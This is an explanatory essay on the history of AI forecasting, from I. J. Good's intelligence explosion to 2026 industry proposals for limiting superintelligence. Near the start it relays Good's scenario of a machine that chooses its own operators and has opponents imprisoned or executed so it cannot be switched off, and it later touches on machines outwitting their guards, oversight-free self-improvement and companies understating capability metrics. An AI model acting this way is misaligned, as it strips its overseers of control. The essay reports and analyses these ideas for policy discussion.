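In a 1959 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good wrote that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he had worked out why an off switch could not replace good aims. A machine that had picked its own operators could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", just as they should with politicians. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the machine in his story has made sure that it can't be removed the way voters remove a politician.

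Bostrom's list begins with ability. The first six questions include how much better a humanlike mind would predict events if it ran a million times faster, and how much information a superintelligence would need to rediscover the greatest human inventions. Four others are about motives and control. Can anyone know what a superintelligence would want? Could its makers program it to be good, or would built-in rules clash with flexible thinking? Could it outwit people who had taken strict precautions? Could one superintelligence control another? Starting with ability makes sense, since nobody can judge a precaution without some idea of what it has to withstand. But the makers have to settle a machine's aims before it exists, and questions about its ability may have no answer until then.

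Nearly everyone before Bostrom wrote about work. The piece after Good's 1962 essay in the same anthology is by the American computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who called unemployment tougher than most work and wanted society to pay for it accordingly. He reasoned that if benefits were generous enough, people would accept half as much money in return for a job. Trappl opens his book with people's worries about their jobs and their privacy. Bostrom doesn't mention jobs in any of his 22 questions. People would have to earn a living in the years before minds far beyond ours arrived, though wages may look like a detail to someone who expects such minds.

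Good was far more interested in world government than his successors were. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and in 1970 he also proposed "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries. Bostrom's list has nothing about governments. He was writing six years after the Soviet Union broke up, when a contest between two superpowers probably seemed less pressing than it had to Good.

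Good also went further than Bostrom on moral status. By 1962 he had written a separate paper on whether an android could feel pain, and he returned to the subject in 1965 and 1970. Bostrom discussed whether a superintelligence would be conscious, but as a clue to what people would choose to do. His list of questions includes how to tell superminds apart if they could merge and divide, but not whether people would owe them anything.

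Several writers wondered what people would live for. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on thinking computers, quotes MIT's Marvin Minsky, who thought that the presence of superior minds would utterly change our activities and aspirations, whether or not we kept control of them. Bostrom asked how people's view of themselves would change, and cited Moravec's picture of humans staring stupidly at machines that explain their discoveries in baby talk. The question arises even if the machines aren't hostile, because perfectly obedient machines could still leave people with nothing difficult to do.

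### What researchers saw ten years ahead

Trappl had practical reasons to ask his questions in 1983. Japan had started its Fifth Generation computer project with $45 million for three years, a group of American companies planned to spend $15 million a year on AI for ten years, and the US Department of Defense had asked for $600 million for military research, mostly in AI. Trappl noticed that defence agencies were hiring more of his colleagues, and that some researchers wondered whether they were in the position of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb.

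He invited twelve AI researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain to a three-day meeting near Vienna. In his guidelines, he asked what results they expected within ten years and how these would affect other sciences, society and the economy. He also invited them to speculate about the long run. He left out sociologists and politicians until a later stage so that everyone at the meeting could argue from the same background, though he accepted that this might lead to omissions.

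The shorter horizon brought out problems that Good had passed over. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) includes a paper by Margaret Boden, a British specialist in AI and the philosophy of mind at the University of Sussex. She considered expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's knowledge and reasoning. If a nurse could get specialist advice from a program, the specialist's standing would fall, and the law might have to assign responsibility for medical decisions differently. The public might also depend less on doctors, lawyers and teachers, which Boden mostly welcomed. But she warned that some programs had taken so long to write, and so many of their programmers had retired or died, that even computer scientists did not fully understand them. She wanted programmers to document clearly what each program did.

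Boden was also worried because she thought most people would conclude from AI that they were mere machines themselves, with no free choice or moral responsibility. She considered this a mistake that could do social harm, so she wanted schools and adult education to correct it. Unlike Minsky's version of the problem, hers didn't require a machine that outdoes people, because it could arise from a misunderstanding of a fairly stupid one.

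### What they largely missed

Critics could complain that the early futurists overlooked private companies, chatbots and inequality. The texts bear this out only in part.

The complaint about companies is fair for most writers on superhuman machines. Good considered what would happen if America and Russia built the first two machines, and Cade thought that building one would take a major national effort. As late as 1997, Bostrom's examples of progress were an American research robot called Cog, a European attempt to model parts of the brain, and the artificial brain that de Garis was building in Japan. Moravec's robot companies and de Garis's later brain-building industry are exceptions. Trappl counted the companies' money, including more than $100 million that investors had put into AI software firms, but his guidelines did not address what would follow if such firms built the most powerful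 systems.

The questions depend on who builds the machine. If the United Nations controlled it, governments would need treaties and a way to settle disputes with each other. If several companies sold similar machines, governments would need inspectors, rules about who pays for damage, and some way to stop a firm from releasing a system too early because a rival is about to. Good's plans for one shared machine don't help with the problems of competing companies.

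The early writers expected conversation with machines, which Turing had made the test of whether machines think. But they mostly pictured one great adviser rather than hundreds of millions of people chatting with it about their homework and their marriages. Boden came closest to predicting this. She reported other writers' prediction that companies would make large profits from systems that people used in place of human contact. She thought those writers grossly underestimated how hard it would be to build an artificial friend, and for almost forty years she was right. She still expected some loss of human contact, because most people readily treat machines as if they were human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on that habit, warns that users may give AI systems unwarranted authority, emotional importance or moral standing.

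Futurists discussed wealth from early on. Butler joked about the Rothschilds in 1865, RAND's automation panel forecast a date for a guaranteed economic minimum, and Nils Nilsson, an American AI researcher, wrote a chapter on employment and income for Trappl's book. Boden thought that society would have to find ways of sharing out work and income, and that income need not depend on having a job. These writers paid much more attention to how people without work would live than to the people who would own AI. If a few shareholders receive most of the income that AI produces, they may also gain enough political influence to block the sharing that Boden proposed.

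### Good's case for starting early

Good's case in 1970 was that even a small chance of such enormous effects justified early discussion, and an association to take it up. According to the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his main reason for raising the matter was the hope that people would have worked through the safeguards by 1980. He gave no calculation, but a simple formula shows what his argument needs:

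$$\text{value of the work} = p \times q \times r \times L.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the machine arrives, *q* the chance that people are asking a well-posed question about it, *r* the share of the loss that their answer would avoid, and *L* the size of the loss. A question is well posed if it still makes sense once the machine exists. For example, "Who should control the world's only ultraintelligent machine?" is not well posed if twenty companies each have one.

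If *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.01, the work is worth 0.0002*L*, or one five-thousandth of the loss. The value for *p* is sceptical, since Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 1997 both put the chance above one half, though over different periods. The values for *q* and *r* are guesses, and nobody has a good way to improve them.

The result means little without a comparison to another use of the same effort. Suppose that Boden's problem, medical programs that nobody fully understands, will cause 10,000 deaths if nobody works on it. The programs are nearly certain to arrive (*p* = 0.9), the question is fairly clear (*q* = 0.8), and good work might prevent a tenth of the deaths (*r* = 0.1), so that work would be worth 720 lives. The table shows what work on Good's machine would be worth with *p* still at 0.1 and *r* at 0.01.

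| Chance that the question is well posed | Loss of 1 million lives | Loss of 100 million lives | Loss of 8 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,600,000 |
| *q* = 0.02 | 20 | 2,000 | 160,000 |
| *q* = 0.002 | 2 | 200 | 16,000 |

With a loss of a million lives, Boden's problem deserves the effort in every row. If the machine might kill everyone, Good's question deserves it unless *q* is below about 0.00009. The answer in the middle column depends on *q*, so two people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about whether to work on it.

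The right-hand column also shows why many people distrust this kind of argument. If *L* is large enough, the other numbers hardly matter, and anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can claim everybody's attention. Counting all the people who might live in future makes *L* larger still. The best protection is to compare disasters of similar size. Moravec's deadly virus and asteroid could also kill everyone, so *L* cancels out of the comparison, which then depends only on *p*, *q* and *r*.

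The formula also assumes that work on a badly posed question is merely wasted. It could do harm. If *s* is the share by which such work increases the loss, the value becomes

$$p\,[\,qr - (1-q)s\,]\,L.$$

With *q* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.01, the value falls to zero when *s* reaches 0.0025. If *s* is higher, starting early makes things worse, and the harm grows with *L*. A possible example is Yudkowsky's early plan to hasten superintelligence because he assumed it would be good by nature.

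The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz had doubts about *q* as early as 1974. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent machine, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible. Good's proposal holds up fairly well against this doubt because he asked only for a discussion, which takes little effort and lets other people point out that a question is badly posed. But his paper attracted hardly any notice, and nobody had founded the association by 1980.

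### Too early to know, too late to change

In the year of Good's deadline, the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge published *The Social Control of Technology*, which explains why the timing is awkward. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control. One of his examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission judged that its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

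In the formula, *q* rises as the machine gets closer, because people know more about it, while *r* falls, because less can still be changed. Suppose *q* starts at 0.2 and *r* at 0.01, for a product of 0.002, and waiting twenty years raises *q* to 0.8. If *r* has only halved by then, the product is 0.004 and waiting was better. If *r* has fallen to 0.001, the product is 0.0008 and more than half the value of the work has been lost by waiting.

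Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct and avoiding heavy dependence on any that they can't. This works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since the company can change it within days. It does not help with the machine Good had in mind, because people can no longer correct a machine that controls its operators. So whether to follow Good or Collingridge depends largely on whether the mistake is reversible. Some early work avoids this choice. For example, Boden's request for clear documentation would have been useful whatever kind of program came next.

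### From "if" to "when"

Collingridge doubted that early questions could be accurate, while Nordmann (2007), a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected in *If and Then* to the way people ask them. The paper mainly discusses nanotechnology and proposals to enhance the human body, but AI is among its examples.

He objected to arguments that begin with "if" and end with a demand. If we could ever defeat ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He argued that some people turn this into the claim that anyone who questions research on ageing now is an accomplice to murder, dropping the "if" without any evidence that the treatment is coming. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

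Nordmann also held that ethical concern is scarce and "must not be squandered on incredible futures". He wanted ethicists to study existing technologies, such as the small radio tags that let buildings and shops track objects, and the electrodes that doctors place in patients' brains to treat tremors or severe depression. Switching these electrodes on or off can change a patient's mood, and he found few ethicists discussing this.

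One of Nordmann's targets was a 2006 essay in which Bostrom argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. He was right that "not impossible" does not supply a value for *p*. But Bostrom was asking readers to consider a possibility, and did not treat it as settled. Good's 1970 argument is also conditional, since it begins by granting that the chance may be small. Nordmann's criticism fits de Garis much better, since de Garis called the war he predicted "almost inevitable" before 2100.

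Nordmann's sense of what was incredible has not held up well. He mocked a workshop report that suggested devices for typing by brain signals might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. It based this on their progress from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The report was a few years too optimistic, but far closer than Nordmann expected. He could fairly answer that these implants detect a patient's attempts to move the mouth and tongue, and do not read thoughts.

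Nordmann's test for whether a speculation is reasonable or idle is whether it guides currently funded research. Good's machine would probably have failed that test in 1970. It passes easily in 2026, when several of the richest AI companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Anyone who accepts the test should now want ethicists to examine that aim, and Nordmann could add that they should examine the companies' promises as well as the machine.

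The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered him in 2008. She argued that limiting ethics to present or likely developments would leave scientists without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. In her view, the worry about speculation is a distraction, and people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

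This is Good's argument again, and it refutes the claim that improbable futures never deserve attention. It is weaker against another of Nordmann's objections, that people cannot intelligibly imagine being radically different from what they are, so some questions about future minds have no clear meaning. If that is so, *q* is close to zero for those questions, and even a large *L* may not make them worth working on. The objection is strongest against Bostrom's question of whether uploaded people would still feel human. It hardly applies to his question of whether a clever machine could talk its way past its guards, because people can understand that question.

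The German philosopher Armin Grunwald later took a position between the two. He accepted speculation about future technologies as long as the people speculating made clear what kind of knowledge they were relying on, but he called it explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, the branch that tells people what to do. The distinction is useful for Bostrom's list, which he offered only as a start, because such a list can suggest questions to study but should not be the basis for a law.

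### What machines ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum thought most writers on computers were asking the wrong sort of question. In 1972 he described the typical essay on the social impact of computers as praising what they had done, mentioning the threats to privacy and jobs, and then explaining that better technology would take care of those threats. These writers never asked whether people should hand a task to a computer at all.

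Joseph Weizenbaum began asking what computers ought not to do because of his experience with ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It was a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might eventually treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. He included the work of judges and therapists, because it requires wisdom and respect that come from living a human life. When John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

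His approach does not depend on forecasting. One can decide today that no machine should sentence a prisoner, and the decision holds whether a capable machine arrives in five years or never. So neither Nordmann's complaint nor the worry about *p* applies. The approach can also be used before people rely on the machine, when Collingridge thought change was easy.

But Weizenbaum's principle is hard to apply to someone who has no human alternative. A person who can't afford a therapist, or has waited months for one, may reasonably prefer a machine to nothing, and many people now confide in chatbots for such reasons. Weizenbaum could reply that a society which offers them a machine will never train enough therapists, but that is a forecast and needs evidence. His principle also gives little guidance on a machine that does only permitted tasks but does them so well that people come to depend on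 it, which was Butler's fear.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce can be tested, at least for ordinary citizens. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

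Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The large sample and advance registration make this good evidence about how individuals react. But participants read only a few headlines, so the experiments cannot show what years of them would do.

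*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate, including whether talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws for future systems and neglect present ones. It concluded that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because AI became far more prominent in those years, which would have raised both kinds of concern. Attention to present harms might also have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

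The remaining disagreement is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can push well-documented harms out of view. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose which problems they work on.

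## How the forecasts changed what they were about

Talk of a future machine can do more than compete for attention. It can make the machine, or the disaster, more or less likely.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He gave the invented example of a sound bank that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Predictions about Halley's comet, he noted, do not alter its orbit. In a footnote he mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called self-defeating, which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen.

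A forecaster therefore has to distinguish the chance of an event if nobody hears the forecast from the chance once people have heard it. Suppose that depositors stay calm if a newspaper puts a bank's chance of failure below 30 per cent, and the bank then has a 2 per cent chance of failing. If the newspaper prints a figure above 30 per cent, they all withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95 per cent. Both 2 and 95 per cent would be accurate forecasts once printed, so the editor's choice between them affects whether the bank fails.

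A warning can change people's behaviour so that no published estimate of the risk is correct. Suppose a dam has an 80 per cent risk of collapse, which repairs would cut to 10 per cent. If the government repairs the dam only when a warning puts the risk above 50 per cent, every possible warning will be wrong. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast does exist if people's response to forecasts has no sudden jumps.

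Merton observed that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite events as proof of having been right from the beginning. Someone whose warning succeeds has a harder time proving it was right, because a disaster that people prevented looks much like one that was never coming. People still tell the programmers who repaired old software before the year 2000 that they were worrying about nothing.

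### From Good's paragraph to the AI companies

Good's forecast could have changed events only if people who built the machines knew of it and acted on it. Documents establish some of these links, but others rest on what the participants said later, and company founders tend to favor appealing stories about how their companies began.

Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay, so the first link is documented. The next link depends on Yudkowsky's own account that he read a passage by Vinge as a teenager and decided what to do with his life. Archived messages show that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote to the extropians' mailing list, but it is harder to establish how much the list influenced either of them.

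Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, began holding a conference called the Singularity Summit in 2006. The investor Peter Thiel was one of the institute's main donors. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, and Thiel's fund was among the company's first investors. Hassabis has said that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. Legg has said that a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that human-level AI was coming.

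Two of OpenAI's founders had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before the company existed. Elon Musk recommended it in 2014. Early in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman recommended it on his blog, where he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists Altman, Musk and Thiel among the book's endorsers.

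Altman made a much larger claim in 2023, when he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than the blog post because Altman was writing eight years later, partly about other people's motives, and was teasing a critic who thought OpenAI should never have existed.

Even if every link from the forecasts to the machines holds, the machines might have been built without the forecasts, because much of the technology had other origins. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 that a large neural network could recognise images far better than rival methods, and Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to improve translation. The forecasts probably had more effect on who built large systems, how soon anyone paid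 for them, and what goal the builders announced. They fit Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the belief was false to begin with, and nobody knows whether Good's was.

### Warnings that became reasons to build

In *Mind Children*, Moravec said that we have very little choice but to rush into an era of intelligent machines if our culture is to remain viable. Cultures compete, he argued, and those that automate become richer and survive bad times better. If the United States alone stopped developing the technology, it would soon lose to hostile armies or to its trading partners' economies, and the ideals behind its decision would then count for little in the world.

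Cade had used much the same reasoning about governments in 1966. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge began reasoning this way between 1983, when he first wrote that the singularity was inevitable, and 1993, when he added that people would do anything to get such an advantage first.

For some people, worry about dangerous AI became a reason to develop it themselves. In a May 2015 email that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made public, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they worried about DeepMind, which was itself founded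 by people worried about dangerous AI.

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all founders of OpenAI, were still making a version of Moravec's case in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they justified building superintelligence despite the risks, partly because they thought stopping it would be difficult and itself risky, since it was getting cheaper to build and more groups were trying.

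Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that when many groups can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously". Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the safer company's practices. He tells recruits to let the firms they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those firms then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this encourages others to do the same.

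Michael Biggs writes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) that the philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect". The name suits these companies. In the legend, a king hears that his son will kill him and has the baby abandoned. Years later, father and son meet as strangers and quarrel, and the son kills him.

Whether Moravec's forecast of competition can be self-fulfilling depends on how much winning is worth. The table below shows invented scores for one company, where higher is better.

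| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 if winning is safe, 2 if it is dangerous | 1 |

If winning is safe, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a forecast that others will race makes no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses that name for the companies' position. But if the winner might also lose control of the machine, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. Suppose the company's payoff is 3 if both wait, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. If the rival waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so waiting is better whenever *q* is above one half. When winning carries this risk, a widely believed forecast that everyone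 will race is enough to make everyone race.

The leaders of AI companies now talk as if winning the race were dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. If the leaders believe this, their main problem is trust.

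Moravec also assumed that if one side stopped, its rivals would carry on at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests that assumption. It estimates that Chinese AI is about 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the Americans. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and train on similar material more cheaply, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. These are estimates of a situation that has never arisen, but they suggest that the United States has more choice than Moravec allowed, at least while it is ahead.

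Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. They think that admitting how hard such predictions are would give governments and companies more room to decide. Merton, too, thought a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people question the belief that started it, but he warned that false ideas do not vanish just because people hear the truth.

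### Religion and politics in the forecasts

Some critics think these beliefs spread for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil share the structure of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises what he calls Apocalyptic AI. Its believers divide the world into mind and body, and feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, and hope to enter it by uploading their minds. The order of events is also similar, since Christian writing has Jesus reign on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem, while the modern version has technology produce a paradise on Earth before machines overthrow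 biological life.

Geraci's analysis fits Moravec, who predicted a comfortable retirement for humans followed by an expansion into space, but it fits other early futurists badly. Wiener offered no paradise, and Good, who thought humanity's survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, did not promise anyone a new body. De Garis's Cosmists want to build gods, but his story ends in a war that kills billions. Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci on different grounds, arguing in the same symposium that the analysis misses the history and politics of race and colonialism.

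In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focused on politics. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly means Ben Goertzel's philosophy, not de Garis's party. They argued that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and that these ideas lie behind the pursuit of AGI. They would prefer developers to build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

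In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) notes that Bostrom sent the extropians' mailing list an email in 1996 that contained a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023, though Grba complains that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Grba also thinks readers could usually replace "superintelligence" in such speculation with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He suspects that AI companies' warnings serve their business, because the warnings lead to the conclusion that only large firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build AGI.

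Grba is less convincing on the arguments themselves. He objects that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This doesn't address Bostrom's claim, which was that control would be useful as a means to almost any purpose.

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces a change among transhumanists, from the Californian extropians, who trusted free individuals and markets to carry people beyond human limits, to the circle around Bostrom at Oxford, who worried about threats to humanity's survival and wanted institutions to manage them. Both groups forecast superhuman minds but disagreed about who should be in charge.

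The political range is wider still among the early writers who were not transhumanists. Wiener refused to share his wartime research with missile builders and offered to help an American trade union prepare for automation. Good wanted the United Nations to own the machine. Trappl's meeting brought together researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain. Anyone who attributes the whole tradition to one ideology has to explain why people with such different politics forecast such similar machines. But Gebru and Torres were mostly criticising later movements and the companies those movements influenced, and Wiener's politics do little to defend them.

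A second reply is that the origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's geometry when he found his laws of planetary motion, and astronomers can check the laws without sharing his theology. Similarly, someone who dislikes the extropians still has to find a mistake in Good's argument to refute it.

The reply is less useful when nobody can check the claim and people rely on experts' judgement instead. Fisher and Severini illustrate this with the surveys that Bostrom used in 2014 to argue that human-level machines would probably arrive by about the middle of the century. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run, and in one survey only 31 per cent of those asked responded. People who already took the singularity seriously were more likely to attend and to answer. Earlier forecasts may therefore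 have shaped the opinions that Bostrom reported as evidence for a new forecast. Readers have less reason to believe the date as a result, though it may still be right.

### Limits on the explosion

By 2026, people at the AI companies were trying to use the forecast to keep it from coming true. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Legg signed the request, according to SmarterX, an AI education company.

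News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces OpenAI's proposal to an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November. Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* eight days later. They wanted the industry to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the limit as safeguards improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control of humanity's future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman admitted this was "not a natural position" for him.

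They proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Companies usually keep such figures secret. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Publishing the figures could raise *q* in the table above, because each company could see whether the others were waiting.

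Anthropic's chief scientist answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity, or the equivalent "loss", measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not the second stage, reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI.

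| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

Kaplan also pointed out that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, which would undermine the figure's use in building trust. Limiting the first stage of training would also push companies towards the second, reinforcement learning. That worried him because, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

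In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov was unsure about, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, a large effect but much less than a stop.

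Kaplan's stated aim was to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", a newer name for Good's intelligence explosion. On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei had proposed a more direct way to prevent it. His plan would forbid companies to use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. He also delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

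A compulsory wait of 60 days between generations would allow only about six a year, however clever the machines become. Each could still be a big improvement, so the rule would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing all rapid progress. It would also give people time to notice a problem, which Wiener's operators lacked.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most over who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants Congress to write them into law, with government agencies or licensed auditors testing the models and a regulator able to block a release. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get regulation that suits it. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with this kind of charge, arguing that businesses usually capture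 regulators slowly and out of sight, and lose influence when an issue becomes politically prominent. If competitors instead agreed privately to slow down, they might break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

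## How accurate the early forecasts were

Making AI companies wait between one generation of models and the next is worthwhile only if I. J. Good was roughly right about runaway progress. Nobody can fully test that forecast yet, but the early writers made many others, and enough of those can now be checked to give some idea of how well the writers judged the future.

### Fixing the terms before looking

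Someone who already knows the outcome of an old forecast can often choose the verdict by choosing how to read the forecast. *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Later in the paper, to avoid ambiguity, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast could therefore be judged wrong if the deadline is 2023, or still open if it is 2030. The later date is fairer because Vinge offered it as a clarification, but a scorer should settle on it before checking what happened in 2023.

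Scoring a forecast also requires knowing what its author actually said. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Muehlhauser, who traced many old AI forecasts to their sources, reports that Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and that the article had other problems, such as calling Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that his view at the time was closer to that of John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists the magazine's version among Minsky's failures.

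Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used fixed rules to reduce each forecast to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if the forecaster named a year with even odds, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median answer. Some phrases still required judgement, such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

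Timing forecasts and conditional forecasts need to be scored separately, because a conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition is never met.

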